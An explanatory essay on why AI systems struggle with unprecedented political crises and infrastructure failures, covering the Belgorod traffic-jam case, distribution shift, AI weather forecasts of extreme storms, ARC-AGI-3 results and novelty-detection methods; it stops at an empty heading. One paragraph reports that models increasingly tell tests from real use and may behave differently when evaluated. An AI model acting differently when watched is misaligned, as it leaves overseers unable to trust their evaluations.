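# Limits of AI context awareness in sudden political crises and infrastructure failures

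## What context awareness means

Context awareness is a system's ability to use facts beyond its immediate input to work out what that input means. This is hardest in an unprecedented event, such as the overnight seizure of a head of state or a citywide power outage, that has no close counterpart in the data used to build the system. Chatbots, trading programs, grid monitors and driverless cars keep running through such events, and people keep consulting them while the facts are still coming in. Coping with such an event takes several abilities, which a case from the start of the war in Ukraine helps to distinguish.

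### The traffic jam near Belgorod

At about three in the morning local time on 24 February 2022, Google Maps showed a traffic jam outside Belgorod, a Russian city near the Ukrainian border. Jeffrey Lewis, a professor of arms control at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, was watching from California with a group of graduate students. Brumfiel (2022), in *Experts worry about the accuracy of online posts depicting the war*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the jam stretched toward Ukraine from the exact spot where the team had already located a Russian armoured unit. Lewis announced the finding on Twitter, and about an hour later Vladimir Putin declared the start of the offensive.

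The accounts differ on why the team checked the map and when Putin made his announcement. Lewis told NPR that the team had asked Google how long the unit would need to reach the border. White (2022), in *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war*, remembers that a student, John Ford, opened the map out of curiosity about whether troop movements would disturb ordinary traffic. Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* puts Putin's announcement hours before the jam. White, who was in the room, and Brumfiel both say it came afterwards, so that order is better supported.

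Two days before the jam, another student had spotted a Russian unit unlike the others in a radar image from the satellite company Capella Space. Its vehicles stood in formation just off the highway, ready to move, and nobody was setting up camp. White then found a TikTok video of the same unit on the road. Lewis told Vice that this earlier work let the team recognise the jam. Without it, they could have mistaken a line of stopped cars at three in the morning for a crash or roadworks.

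The call that night involved four tasks: detecting a signal, recognising what it meant, predicting what would follow, and responding. Google Maps detected the signal. It pools location data from people's phones to estimate how fast traffic is moving, as *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) explains. Lewis thought the phones almost certainly belonged to civilians blocked by the column rather than to careless soldiers, though Google did not answer Vice's questions about this. The people in California recognised the jam as armour pulling out, predicted an invasion, and responded. Lewis got on the phone and then tweeted, while the students searched for livestreams from Ukrainian cities.

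Google Maps performs all four tasks for traffic. It detects slow-moving phones, classifies them as congestion, forecasts the delay and reroutes drivers. It made no mistake as a traffic service that night. Whether a system has context awareness therefore depends on the question someone wants it to answer.

The case is limited evidence for the value of human insight. Nobody had given Google's software the radar image or built it to look for wars, while the team had a second source of data and a reason to compare it with the first. White also writes that an invasion had come to seem inevitable, with only the date in doubt, so the team was looking for roughly what it found. The story is famous because the team was right, so a fair test of the method would also have to include any cases in which analysts mistook an unusual traffic jam near a border for an attack.

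### Three terms that sound alike

"Context-aware" entered computing in 1994, when Schilit and Theimer used the term for software that adapts to its location, the people and objects nearby, and changes in these over time. In *Understanding and Using Context* (2001), Dey found such lists too narrow. He defined context as any information that helps to characterise the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application, and called a system context-aware if it uses context to provide something relevant to the user's task. The standard example is an electronic guide for an indoor tour. The visitor's companions are context because their presence may change which sites are worth seeing, but the weather is not, since it doesn't affect the tour.

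Dey refuses to list the aspects of a situation that matter because they change from one situation to the next. This is a problem in emergencies, because someone has to decide beforehand which sensors to install and which data to connect. In Dey's toolkit, small programs called widgets each collect one type of information, and an interpreter combines their readings to conclude, for instance, that a meeting is going on in a conference room. The interpreter can use only what the widgets supply. Dey concedes that designers will not think of everything individual users need, and a traffic service with no access to satellite images is a larger example of the same problem.

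Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, uses a related term, *situation awareness*. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes its definition from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. A pilot goes through all three by noticing that the fuel gauge is falling, realising that a tank is leaking, and working out that the aircraft will not reach its destination. The levels correspond closely to detecting, recognising and predicting. They don't include response, because a person can understand a situation and still act badly.

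Situation awareness is what a person or team knows at a given moment. A team has it to the degree that each member knows what their own job requires, and information held only by a colleague who has no use for it does not help. Before Ford opened the map, Google had the traffic data and the students had the radar image. The National Academies committee wanted AI systems to build comparable models of a situation from varied contextual information, and to account for causes so that they could project what would happen next. In 2022 it judged that AI based on machine learning could generally do only simple parts of this work, such as sorting images. That judgement predates ChatGPT and no longer describes what AI can do, but the committee's description of what a system would need to follow a crisis still holds.

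AI safety researchers use a similar phrase, *situational awareness*, but they mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which takes the term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes it as the skill of identifying which knowledge is relevant to the model and the setting in which it runs, and using that knowledge to choose actions. *Taken out of context* (2023) adds that the knowledge has to be self-locating. A man might know many facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he himself is Brad Pitt. Likewise, a model might contain detailed information about how developers test models of its type without connecting that information to itself.

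This usage reflects a worry that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) points out. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. It is in dispute how much self-knowledge lies behind this behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted, partly because a model may recognise a public test only because it has memorised it.

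This kind of self-knowledge matters for judging news, though it has little to do with reading a traffic jam. A chatbot can sensibly judge a report of an event that happened after its training only if it takes into account that its information stops at some date. Otherwise it may treat true news as an error, as some chatbots did when they denied that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had been captured in January 2026.

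### Learning from the past, and following rules

Most of what is now called AI learns from examples. Such a model is a network of simple units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far it is from the one the developers wanted, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Bengio and colleagues put the number of examples at billions or trillions. A language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is trained this way on text from across the internet and learns to predict and produce more of it. After training, the weights hold patterns from that text, and events in the world do not change them unless the model is trained further.

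A model can go wrong when the data it is used on differs from the data it was trained on, a difference called *distribution shift*. This happened to Google Maps in 2020. To forecast traffic further into a journey, the service combines live speeds with each road's history. One Californian freeway, for example, typically runs at 65 miles an hour early in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. When the pandemic lockdowns cut traffic worldwide by up to half, according to Lau, years of records no longer matched how the roads behaved. Google changed its models to favour patterns from the most recent two to four weeks. That is sensible for a change that lasts for months, but it does very little for one that began an hour ago, because only the live readings reflect it.

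A shift does not always produce a failure. The Belgorod jam was unusual for the hour, but the map displayed it correctly because measuring how slowly phones are moving doesn't depend on past examples. A forecast of how long the jam would last would have been less reliable, because past jams on that road had other causes.

A language model's training data end at a date called its *knowledge cutoff*. The main stage of training takes weeks or months, and more training and testing follow, so a model is already somewhat out of date when it is released. Developers can narrow the gap by training the model further on newer material. They can also add *retrieval*, in which software searches the web or an archive and gives the results to the model before it answers.

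Retrieval supplies missing facts but does not change a model's weights, so it helps more with an old cutoff than with distribution shift. A model with web search can find a report of a government's fall within seconds of its publication. But it will still estimate what happens next largely from patterns in governments that fell before its cutoff, unless the search also finds a better basis for the estimate.

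Much of the automation used in a crisis follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as disconnecting a power line if its current exceeds a set value, or halting trading if a share price falls by a set amount. A fixed-rule system has no training data or cutoff, so its failures do not come from having learned only from the past. It fails because the engineers did not foresee a situation, or foresaw it and chose the wrong response. Fixing it means rewriting the rule, whereas a learned model may need new data. One advantage of fixed rules is that engineers can read them and work out in advance what they would do in a case that has never occurred. This is much harder with learned models because their inner workings remain poorly understood, as Bengio and colleagues note.

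Context awareness does not require learning either. A programmer could write the rule about companions for Dey's tour guide by hand. Many products combine hand-written rules with learning, including the driverless taxis that stalled during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. When such a product fails, it helps to ask which part was responsible.

### Why political crises and infrastructure failures belong together

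Invasions and power cuts pose similar problems for automated systems. Both are rare, so the systems have few examples to learn from and engineers have few chances to discover that a rule is wrong. Both also develop quickly. The traffic jam near Belgorod appeared about an hour before the announcement, so an analyst who waited for official confirmation could not have given any warning.

The first reports are also unreliable. In the first days of the war, a TikTok video of a woman showing how to start a Russian armoured vehicle drew more than seven million views, and people shared it as the work of Ukrainian forces or the resistance. She was a Russian mechanic and video blogger who had filmed herself in Russia weeks earlier, Brumfiel reported, citing a Reuters fact-check. Genuine footage could also mislead. A clip of a few Russian soldiers surrendering fed stories of mass desertion that did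 not seem to be true. The Center for Information Resilience, a British group, collected about a hundred posts a day and put only the verified ones on its map. Without a similar check, a language model that retrieves posts would take in the popular ones along with the accurate ones.

The information itself can also disappear. White writes that the Middlebury team had to change its methods as Russian forces shut down security cameras, cut the power in Ukrainian cities and retaliated against civilians who shared what they saw. Culliford (2022), in *Google temporarily disables Google Maps live traffic data in Ukraine*, reported for Reuters that by the Sunday after the invasion Google had switched off the country's public traffic layer to protect local communities, after consulting regional authorities among others. Anyone studying the map from abroad lost the live data, though drivers using turn-by-turn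 navigation kept it. A blackout can also cut off information without anyone intending it, as phone masts run out of battery power and control rooms lose contact with crews in the field.

Software may keep producing answers when it has little current data. According to Google's developer documentation, its predictions of slowdowns rely more heavily on historical data on roads with few live signals. This is reasonable on an ordinary night, when a road with no phones on it is probably empty. During a blackout or a bombardment, however, phones may have stopped sending signals because of the event itself. The forecast would then rely most on historical data when that data least resembles current conditions.

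## Why training on the past may leave a model unprepared for new events

Google's traffic predictions rely most on old records when live signals disappear. According to a more general argument, every system that learns from data has a similar weakness. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers fit a model to data from the past.
2. An unprecedented event has no close counterpart in those data.
3. The data therefore do not determine what the model will output when such an event occurs.
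4. So nobody has good reason to trust that output.

Step 1 does not hold for automation that follows hand-written rules, so the argument applies only to learned models.

Many different curves pass through the same ten dots, and they can diverge beyond those dots. Similarly, two networks can give the same output for every training example but different outputs for a case far from all of them. Which network a developer gets depends on its design and on chance, such as the random starting values of its weights.

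A model can still be right about an event unlike any in its training data. A straight line fitted to past measurements stays accurate beyond them if the real relationship is linear, and a neural network's design may happen to fit the world just as well. Training on history therefore does not guarantee that a model will fail when something new happens, but its record on familiar cases does not show how well it will do.

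Suppose a model errs on 1% of familiar cases, and 5% of the cases it will meet are of kinds absent from its training data. The familiar 95% contribute 0.95 percentage points of error. The other 5% contribute nothing if the model gets them all right and five points if it gets them all wrong, so its total error rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. Testing the model on more past records would make the 1% estimate more precise, but it would not narrow this range, because those records contain none of the unfamiliar cases.

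An error rate counts every mistake equally, so a rate of 5.95% may look tolerable even if some mistakes do far more harm than others. If a mistake in an unfamiliar case does a hundred times as much harm as one in a familiar case, the expected harm over a hundred cases ranges from about 1 unit to about 501.

### Four kinds of novelty

An event can be new to a model in several quite different ways. The simplest is a value beyond the recorded range. The Siberian heatwave of early 2020, for example, broke local temperature records. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) included it in a large test of weather models.

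An event can also be a new combination of familiar parts. Dubai's rainfall in 2024 was unprecedented for the city, yet the AI weather model GraphCast predicted it well. Zhang and colleagues see this as a hint that a model can predict an event new to one region if it resembles past extremes in others.

Sometimes every reading looks normal but its meaning has changed. The phones standing still outside Belgorod sent the same signals as phones in any other queue. Bank capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses, can be misleading in a similar way. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) point out in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that some of the banks with the highest apparent capital before 2008 failed anyway because the capital was insufficient or illusory. Novelty detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, has little to detect in such cases.

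Finally, people's reactions to a model, or to a policy based on one, can cause a new event. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) retells the standard example from economics, the Phillips curve. Past data showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so governments tried to reduce unemployment by raising inflation. Firms and workers then changed how they set prices and wages, and the relationship no longer held. Further attempts produced inflation without reducing unemployment. Likewise, traders with similar models can herd and cause a fall in prices that was in none of the models' data.

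### Financial crises as unknown-unknowns

Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, have developed this argument most fully for financial crises. They note that a typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, so a century of its records contains two or three. Markets generate terabytes of data every day, but nearly all of it describes ordinary conditions. Banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one, when they hoard cash and sell whatever they can. Their behaviour on ordinary days therefore reveals little about how they will act in a crisis.

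Financial crises also differ in the details that regulators have to act on, even though the same three weaknesses lie behind nearly all of them: heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and markets too opaque for firms to trust each other. Danielsson and Uthemann consider these differences almost inevitable, since regulators would have prevented a crisis they had foreseen in detail. In 2008 the decisive detail was that banks had packaged risky mortgages into complex securities and kept the portions whose risks they modelled worst. This was obvious afterwards, but beforehand it was one of an enormous number of signals, most of them false alarms. The most severe crises are therefore "unknown-unknowns", events whose probability nobody can estimate in advance.

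Financial regulation adds to the problem because banks look for ways around each new rule, and the results may become visible only once a crisis has begun. Banks do not tell regulators how they would behave under stress, and they probably do not know themselves. Danielsson and Uthemann observe that datasets do not include what is hidden, and they conclude that AI is most likely to be wrong when its decisions matter most.

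Danielsson and Uthemann propose six questions for judging whether AI suits a task in financial regulation. Does it have enough data? Are the rules of the domain fixed? Can anyone give it clear objectives? Does the authority using it make decisions on its own? Can someone be held responsible for its mistakes? Would those mistakes be catastrophic? On these questions, AI is well suited to everyday supervision, such as looking for fraud, because data are plentiful, rules change slowly and a single error does little harm, but it is poorly suited to resolving a systemic crisis. Only the questions about data and rules concern learning from the past. Even an AI that coped perfectly with new events would need someone to define "financial stability" and take responsibility for the result.

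Much of this reasoning also applies to people. If crises begin where regulators are not looking, they surprise human regulators too, so the argument gives no reason to think a person would do better. In their 2024 paper, the two economists urge authorities to build their own AI systems, connect them to those of private firms and use them in a crisis to simulate possible responses, though they concede that firms would find ways to game the authorities' systems. They also acknowledge that no notable AI-driven crisis has yet tested their reasoning.

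### What happened when researchers removed the strongest storms

Weather offers a cleaner test because the atmosphere does not react to forecasts, its physical laws stay the same, and researchers can deliberately withhold events from a model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They trained some copies on all the weather records from 1979 to 2015. For other copies, they deleted every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms.

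The deletion cut the data by a quarter. To check whether having less data could explain any failure, the team trained a control group on data that kept all the strong storms but lost a random quarter of the samples. They trained another group without strong storms from the North Atlantic, and another without those from the western Pacific. Each group had five models, and the team tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

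The fully trained copies and the control group forecast these cyclones fairly well, though they tended to underestimate the storms' strength. The copies trained without strong storms failed to predict how strong the cyclones would become. In 2023 the winds of Hurricane Lee rose by 85 miles an hour in a single day, but every forecast from these copies showed the storm weakening at first. Their predicted pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days, while Sun and colleagues put the true minimum at 960. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the model weakened it towards the strengths found in that data.

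Nothing in the output signalled a problem. On everyday weather and weaker cyclones, the same copies were about as accurate as the others, so testing only on those would have given no reason to prefer one version to another. This is the same situation as in the arithmetic above, except that here the researchers could look up the missing number.

The reduced data still contained many low pressures from storms outside the tropics, so the model did not fail simply because low pressure was new to it. But those storms work differently. Their low pressure often comes without strong winds, whereas in a tropical cyclone the two go together. Tropical cyclones from another ocean were much more useful as training data. Copies of the model trained without one basin's strong storms forecast strengthening for every Category 5 cyclone tested in that basin. In the western Pacific, they roughly matched the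 fully trained copies on 3 of 13 storms. An event's closest counterpart in the training data may therefore be on the other side of the world, provided the same mechanism drives both.

Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to behave similarly, but they tested only one model and one type of extreme weather. Later comparisons covered more models and more types of extreme weather, and their results conflict.

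### Record heat, and a dispute about averages

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with HRES, a leading physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They collected about 249,000 readings from 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for heat, cold or wind at a given location and month. The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on the record-breaking readings at almost every forecast length. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a reading broke the record. The models behaved as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

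Within six months, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reversed the result for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They objected that the earlier comparison used different kinds of forecast. Developers had trained those AI models to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average outcome, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of events. If the record is 38 degrees and the temperature is equally likely to reach 34 or 40, the forecast that minimises squared error is 37, below the record, despite an even chance of breaking it. HRES may forecast 40.

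Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of many forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes, from two newer AI systems and the European Centre's physics-based model. They looked at heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI systems. The AI systems also gave more accurate probabilities of a record.

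Physics alone evidently did not guarantee good forecasts of extremes. The physics-based ensemble was overconfident, with individual forecasts that were too similar to one another. A standard statistical correction cut its share of missed records to 9–16%, level with the AI systems, but its probabilities were still less accurate than theirs.

The point about averages weakens the evidence for a cap, but it does not explain the result of the cyclone experiment, in which every copy of the model had the same design and training objective and only the data differed. A more likely reason for the contrast is that many heat records are less novel than they sound. Both studies of records define them by location and month, so a temperature that sets an April record in one place may be normal there in June, or in April a few hundred kilometres to the south. A model that has learned how hot air masses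 behave therefore has many similar cases to draw on, while the copies of FourCastNet trained without strong storms had none.

Some of the newer systems still tend to underestimate the strength of cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 storms. FGN, a Google DeepMind model that Wessel and colleagues had also tested, located the storm better than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 whose tracks could be scored. But FGN and a second AI model tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

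### The hurricane forecasts of 2026

The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in 2025. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). By September 2026 its track forecasts were more accurate than the centre's official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, the hurricane expert Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

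In October the National Hurricane Center relied heavily on an AI model to forecast Hurricane Isaias. Many physics-based models predicted a weaker storm on a different track, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, but the centre forecast a Category 2 hurricane from its first advisory. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, at that strength. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models had at first predicted a track towards south-eastern Louisiana.

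These successes weaken the argument less than they seem to, because a hurricane's path depends largely on the broad winds around it, and those winds are not rare. Copies of FourCastNet trained without strong storms predicted tracks about as well as the other copies. A model can therefore predict tracks very well and still be unreliable on a storm of unfamiliar strength.

Intensity is harder to forecast, and DeepMind's model has had success there too. In 2025 it gave forecasters the confidence to predict, about three days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica, that the Category 1 storm would reach Category 5. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) also reports that a DeepMind representative warned against reading too much into one storm. Category 5 storms were also not new, since earlier ones appear in the weather records such models learn from.

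Other AI models have done worse on intensity. The European Centre's model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but showed almost no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, attributes the difficulty to sparse data. Hurricanes often pass through their most important stages over open ocean, where there are few instruments, and satellites capture only part of a storm's structure.

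Forecasters have come to trust DeepMind's model because of its results, without knowing how it reaches them. Lowry told KJZZ that nobody knows why AI models get a forecast right or wrong. Forecasters have reason to expect the equations in a physics-based model to hold in a storm stronger than any on record, but their trust in a learned model comes mainly from its track record, which includes no such storm.

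One way to fill the gap is to simulate the missing storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their simulation it turned west towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Developers could train models on such storms, and step 2 would then no longer hold for storms of this kind. This requires a simulator that produces realistic storms. No comparable simulator exists for a coup or a bank run, in which the people involved may not know beforehand what they will do.

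### New proofs and unfamiliar games

AI systems now solve open mathematical problems. The proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training data, so a model that learned from the past can produce something new and correct.

AI systems have also struggled with unfamiliar interactive games. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system into a game-like environment without stating the rules or the goal. The system has to experiment, work out what counts as success and plan its moves. Scores depend on efficiency, so a system that needs ten times as many actions as a capable human gets 1% rather than 10%. At the launch in March 2026, people had solved all 135 environments and every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an environment for which people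 had written it custom software, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. At that point, the benchmark looked like good evidence that AI could not handle unfamiliar situations.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that, with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves, the model scored 99.9% and solved 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median human. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% with an adapter.

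These results refute the claim that learning from the past rules out handling anything new. They also show that the four steps wrongly treat training data as a model's only source of information. Training data may not determine what a system does in a strange game, but each move gives the system more information. In the standard setup, the model can keep notes on what it has found, so it learns about the environment without any change to its weights. In mathematics, a model can find errors by checking each step of an attempted proof. A new proof also largely recombines familiar parts, since it uses the same rules of inference as thousands of older proofs.

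In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Proofs and games are verifiable because it is clear whether an attempt has succeeded. Working out what a sudden political crisis means is closer to open-ended work. As evidence of this gap, they report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers leading AI agents produced when they carried out open-ended research.

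This is weak evidence for a conclusion about crises, because Kapoor and colleagues were studying whether AI can automate AI research. They also describe these as first results, to be repeated with newer models, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly such results can become outdated. A paper's rejection also does not show that novelty was the problem, since a paper on a familiar question can be poor too.

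Whether a task is verifiable or open-ended also does not determine whether it is familiar or new. Weather forecasting is one of the easiest tasks to verify, since anyone can compare a forecast with the weather a few days later, but the weather model FourCastNet still failed on storms stronger than those in its training data. Writing a briefing on a routine election is open-ended but may involve nothing new.

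In a crisis, when an answer can be checked matters more than whether it can be checked in principle. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can spend a few moves on experiments, and a mathematician can discard a failed proof before anyone relies on it. Someone forecasting the outcome of a coup in its first hour learns whether the forecast was right only after others have acted on it. Some questions in a crisis can be checked early, such as whether a power line is live or whether several independent reporters confirm an arrest. Current AI systems with access to the right sources may do well on these questions even if the event has no precedent. Studies of how language models reasoned about the 2026 Iran war come closer than any proof or game to testing the harder questions, which can't be checked early.

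Experimenting is also riskier when other people are involved. An ARC-AGI-3 environment responds to a wrong move according to fixed rules, but a bank that sells assets to find out how nervous investors are may cause a run.

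## How automated systems detect that something is unfamiliar

The copies of FourCastNet trained without strong storms gave no warning that Hurricane Lee was outside the range of their training data. Novelty detection is meant to provide such a warning so that people know not to rely on the model's answer, though it doesn't correct the answer.

### Score, threshold, response

A novelty detector scores how much each input differs from the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm, declines to answer or hands the case to a person.

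Developers usually use familiar data to set the threshold for flagging an input, because they have few or no examples of unfamiliar inputs. They score ordinary inputs that they kept out of training and choose a threshold that only, say, 5% of those scores exceed. This fixes the false-alarm rate for as long as ordinary conditions last, but it doesn't measure what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

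*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for a robot that reads gauges at industrial sites. It uses two models that predict the next frame of the robot's video. One was trained on successful inspections and the other on known failures, such as equipment blocking the view. A high prediction error from the success model alone means a known failure, and a high error from both means an anomaly. The detector sorted videos with over 90% accuracy, and earlier than a human observer. But the anomalies in the test were glare, shadows and blur, which are fairly harmless because the robot then reports no reading, and the test did not include a new and dangerous fault.

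### What each way of scoring misses

One common detection method scores an input by its distance from the training examples. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, before producing an answer, and the detector measures how far these are from the features of the training examples. However, a network learns only the features its task requires. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether a distance score could identify dogs as unfamiliar. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The distance score had an AUC of only 0.537 because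 the network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped.

A system can also use a model's confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier gives a probability for each label it was trained on, and a low top probability is treated as a sign of novelty. But uncertainty about which label fits is different from unfamiliarity. An ordinary photograph can get a low top probability because it shows two objects. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may also label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

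Developers can also train several models and measure how much they disagree. Models that fit the same data often give different answers on inputs unlike that data, like the curves through ten dots, so disagreement suggests that an input is unfamiliar. This fails when the models all make the same mistake, as the FourCastNet copies did when they all predicted that Lee would weaken at first. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a score based on uncertainty about the model's weights also became less useful as the amount of familiar training data grew, because the plausible models became more alike.

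Reconstruction error is the approach closest to the inspection robot's. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) explains that the model rebuilds its input, and the error in the result is the score. This assumes that the model rebuilds only familiar things well. But a versatile model may rebuild unfamiliar things just as well, and a noisy picture of something ordinary may produce a large error. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion transformer, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, could fail completely as a detector when its training error served as the score.

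Showing a model examples of strange inputs and teaching it a category for "anything else" may only help it reject inputs that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues tested this method on a network that had learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the strange examples. The network then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. A detector trained on past crises may likewise recognise only crises that resemble them.

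### What the theory rules out

Every score involves a guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Suppose a sensor's normal readings scatter around 0 and its crisis readings scatter around 2, both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of −2 and +2 are equally rare in normal times, so a detector that looks only for rarity gives them the same score. But +2 is about seven times as likely in a crisis as in normal times, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. Someone who has only the normal readings can't know whether high or low readings are the ones that suggest a crisis.

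Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call the detection of unfamiliar data learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the amount of training data grows. The same algorithm must do this for every kind of unfamiliar data in a specified set.

Researchers have proved that no algorithm can learn from familiar data alone to match the best available detector in every possible situation, unless none of the available detectors can distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The obstacle is that the same input can occur in both familiar and unfamiliar situations, and familiar data alone do not show which verdict is better for that input.

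Ruling out overlap does not always help. Detection remains unlearnable if three conditions hold:

- For every input, at least one of the available detectors would call it unfamiliar.
- The available detectors have limited complexity, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension.
- There is no upper limit on how many distinct inputs a detector may accept as familiar.

Fang and colleagues also found cases where detection is learnable, such as when images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits when AUC is the measure of success.

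Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection is not always learnable, even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap and the detectors' complexity is unrestricted. Detection becomes learnable if a minimum gap separates the two kinds of data, although the number of examples needed may then have no fixed upper limit.

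These theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to catch every kind of novelty, but a particular detector may still work well on a particular kind. In crises, the assumption of a gap between familiar and unfamiliar data is doubtful because the readings can look ordinary, as they did outside Belgorod.

### Detecting harm to the model

Much recent work tries to detect only the changes in conditions that make a model's predictions worse. A hospital model may remain accurate even though its mix of patients changes each year, in which case an alarm only wastes time. Detecting worse predictions is difficult because the correct answers needed to check them often arrive late. In credit scoring and fraud detection, they take weeks to months, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

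*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitoring method based on disagreement between predictions. D3M trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs, then samples from that range to get many slightly different sets of predictions. It draws batches of familiar inputs and, for each batch, records the highest rate at which any sampled set disagrees with the main model. Once the model is in use, D3M makes the same calculation for each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values.

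The results depended on the task and batch size. On heart-disease data from other hospitals, D3M detected the model's decline 38% of the time with batches of 10 patients and 69% with batches of 50, but the rates varied widely between runs. On tissue images from other hospitals, it did so 89% and 99% of the time. An older method, Detectron, detected declines more often in six of nine comparisons, but it needs access to the original training data while the model is in use.

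Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicted deaths within 14 days among hospital patients. They trained the model on records from before 2018. Its accuracy barely changed on later patients, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained it on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on a group that included patients of other ages, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

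This helps more with gradual change than with a sudden event, which may be over before a batch of 50 comparable cases exists. D3M also uses only the inputs, so it cannot detect a change in what they mean if the inputs themselves stay the same. One remedy is to get some correct answers quickly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of checked cases with many unchecked ones, and reports faster and more accurate warnings than methods that use only one kind. In the first hours of a coup or a bank run, even a few cases may be hard to check.

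### Fault, oddity or crisis

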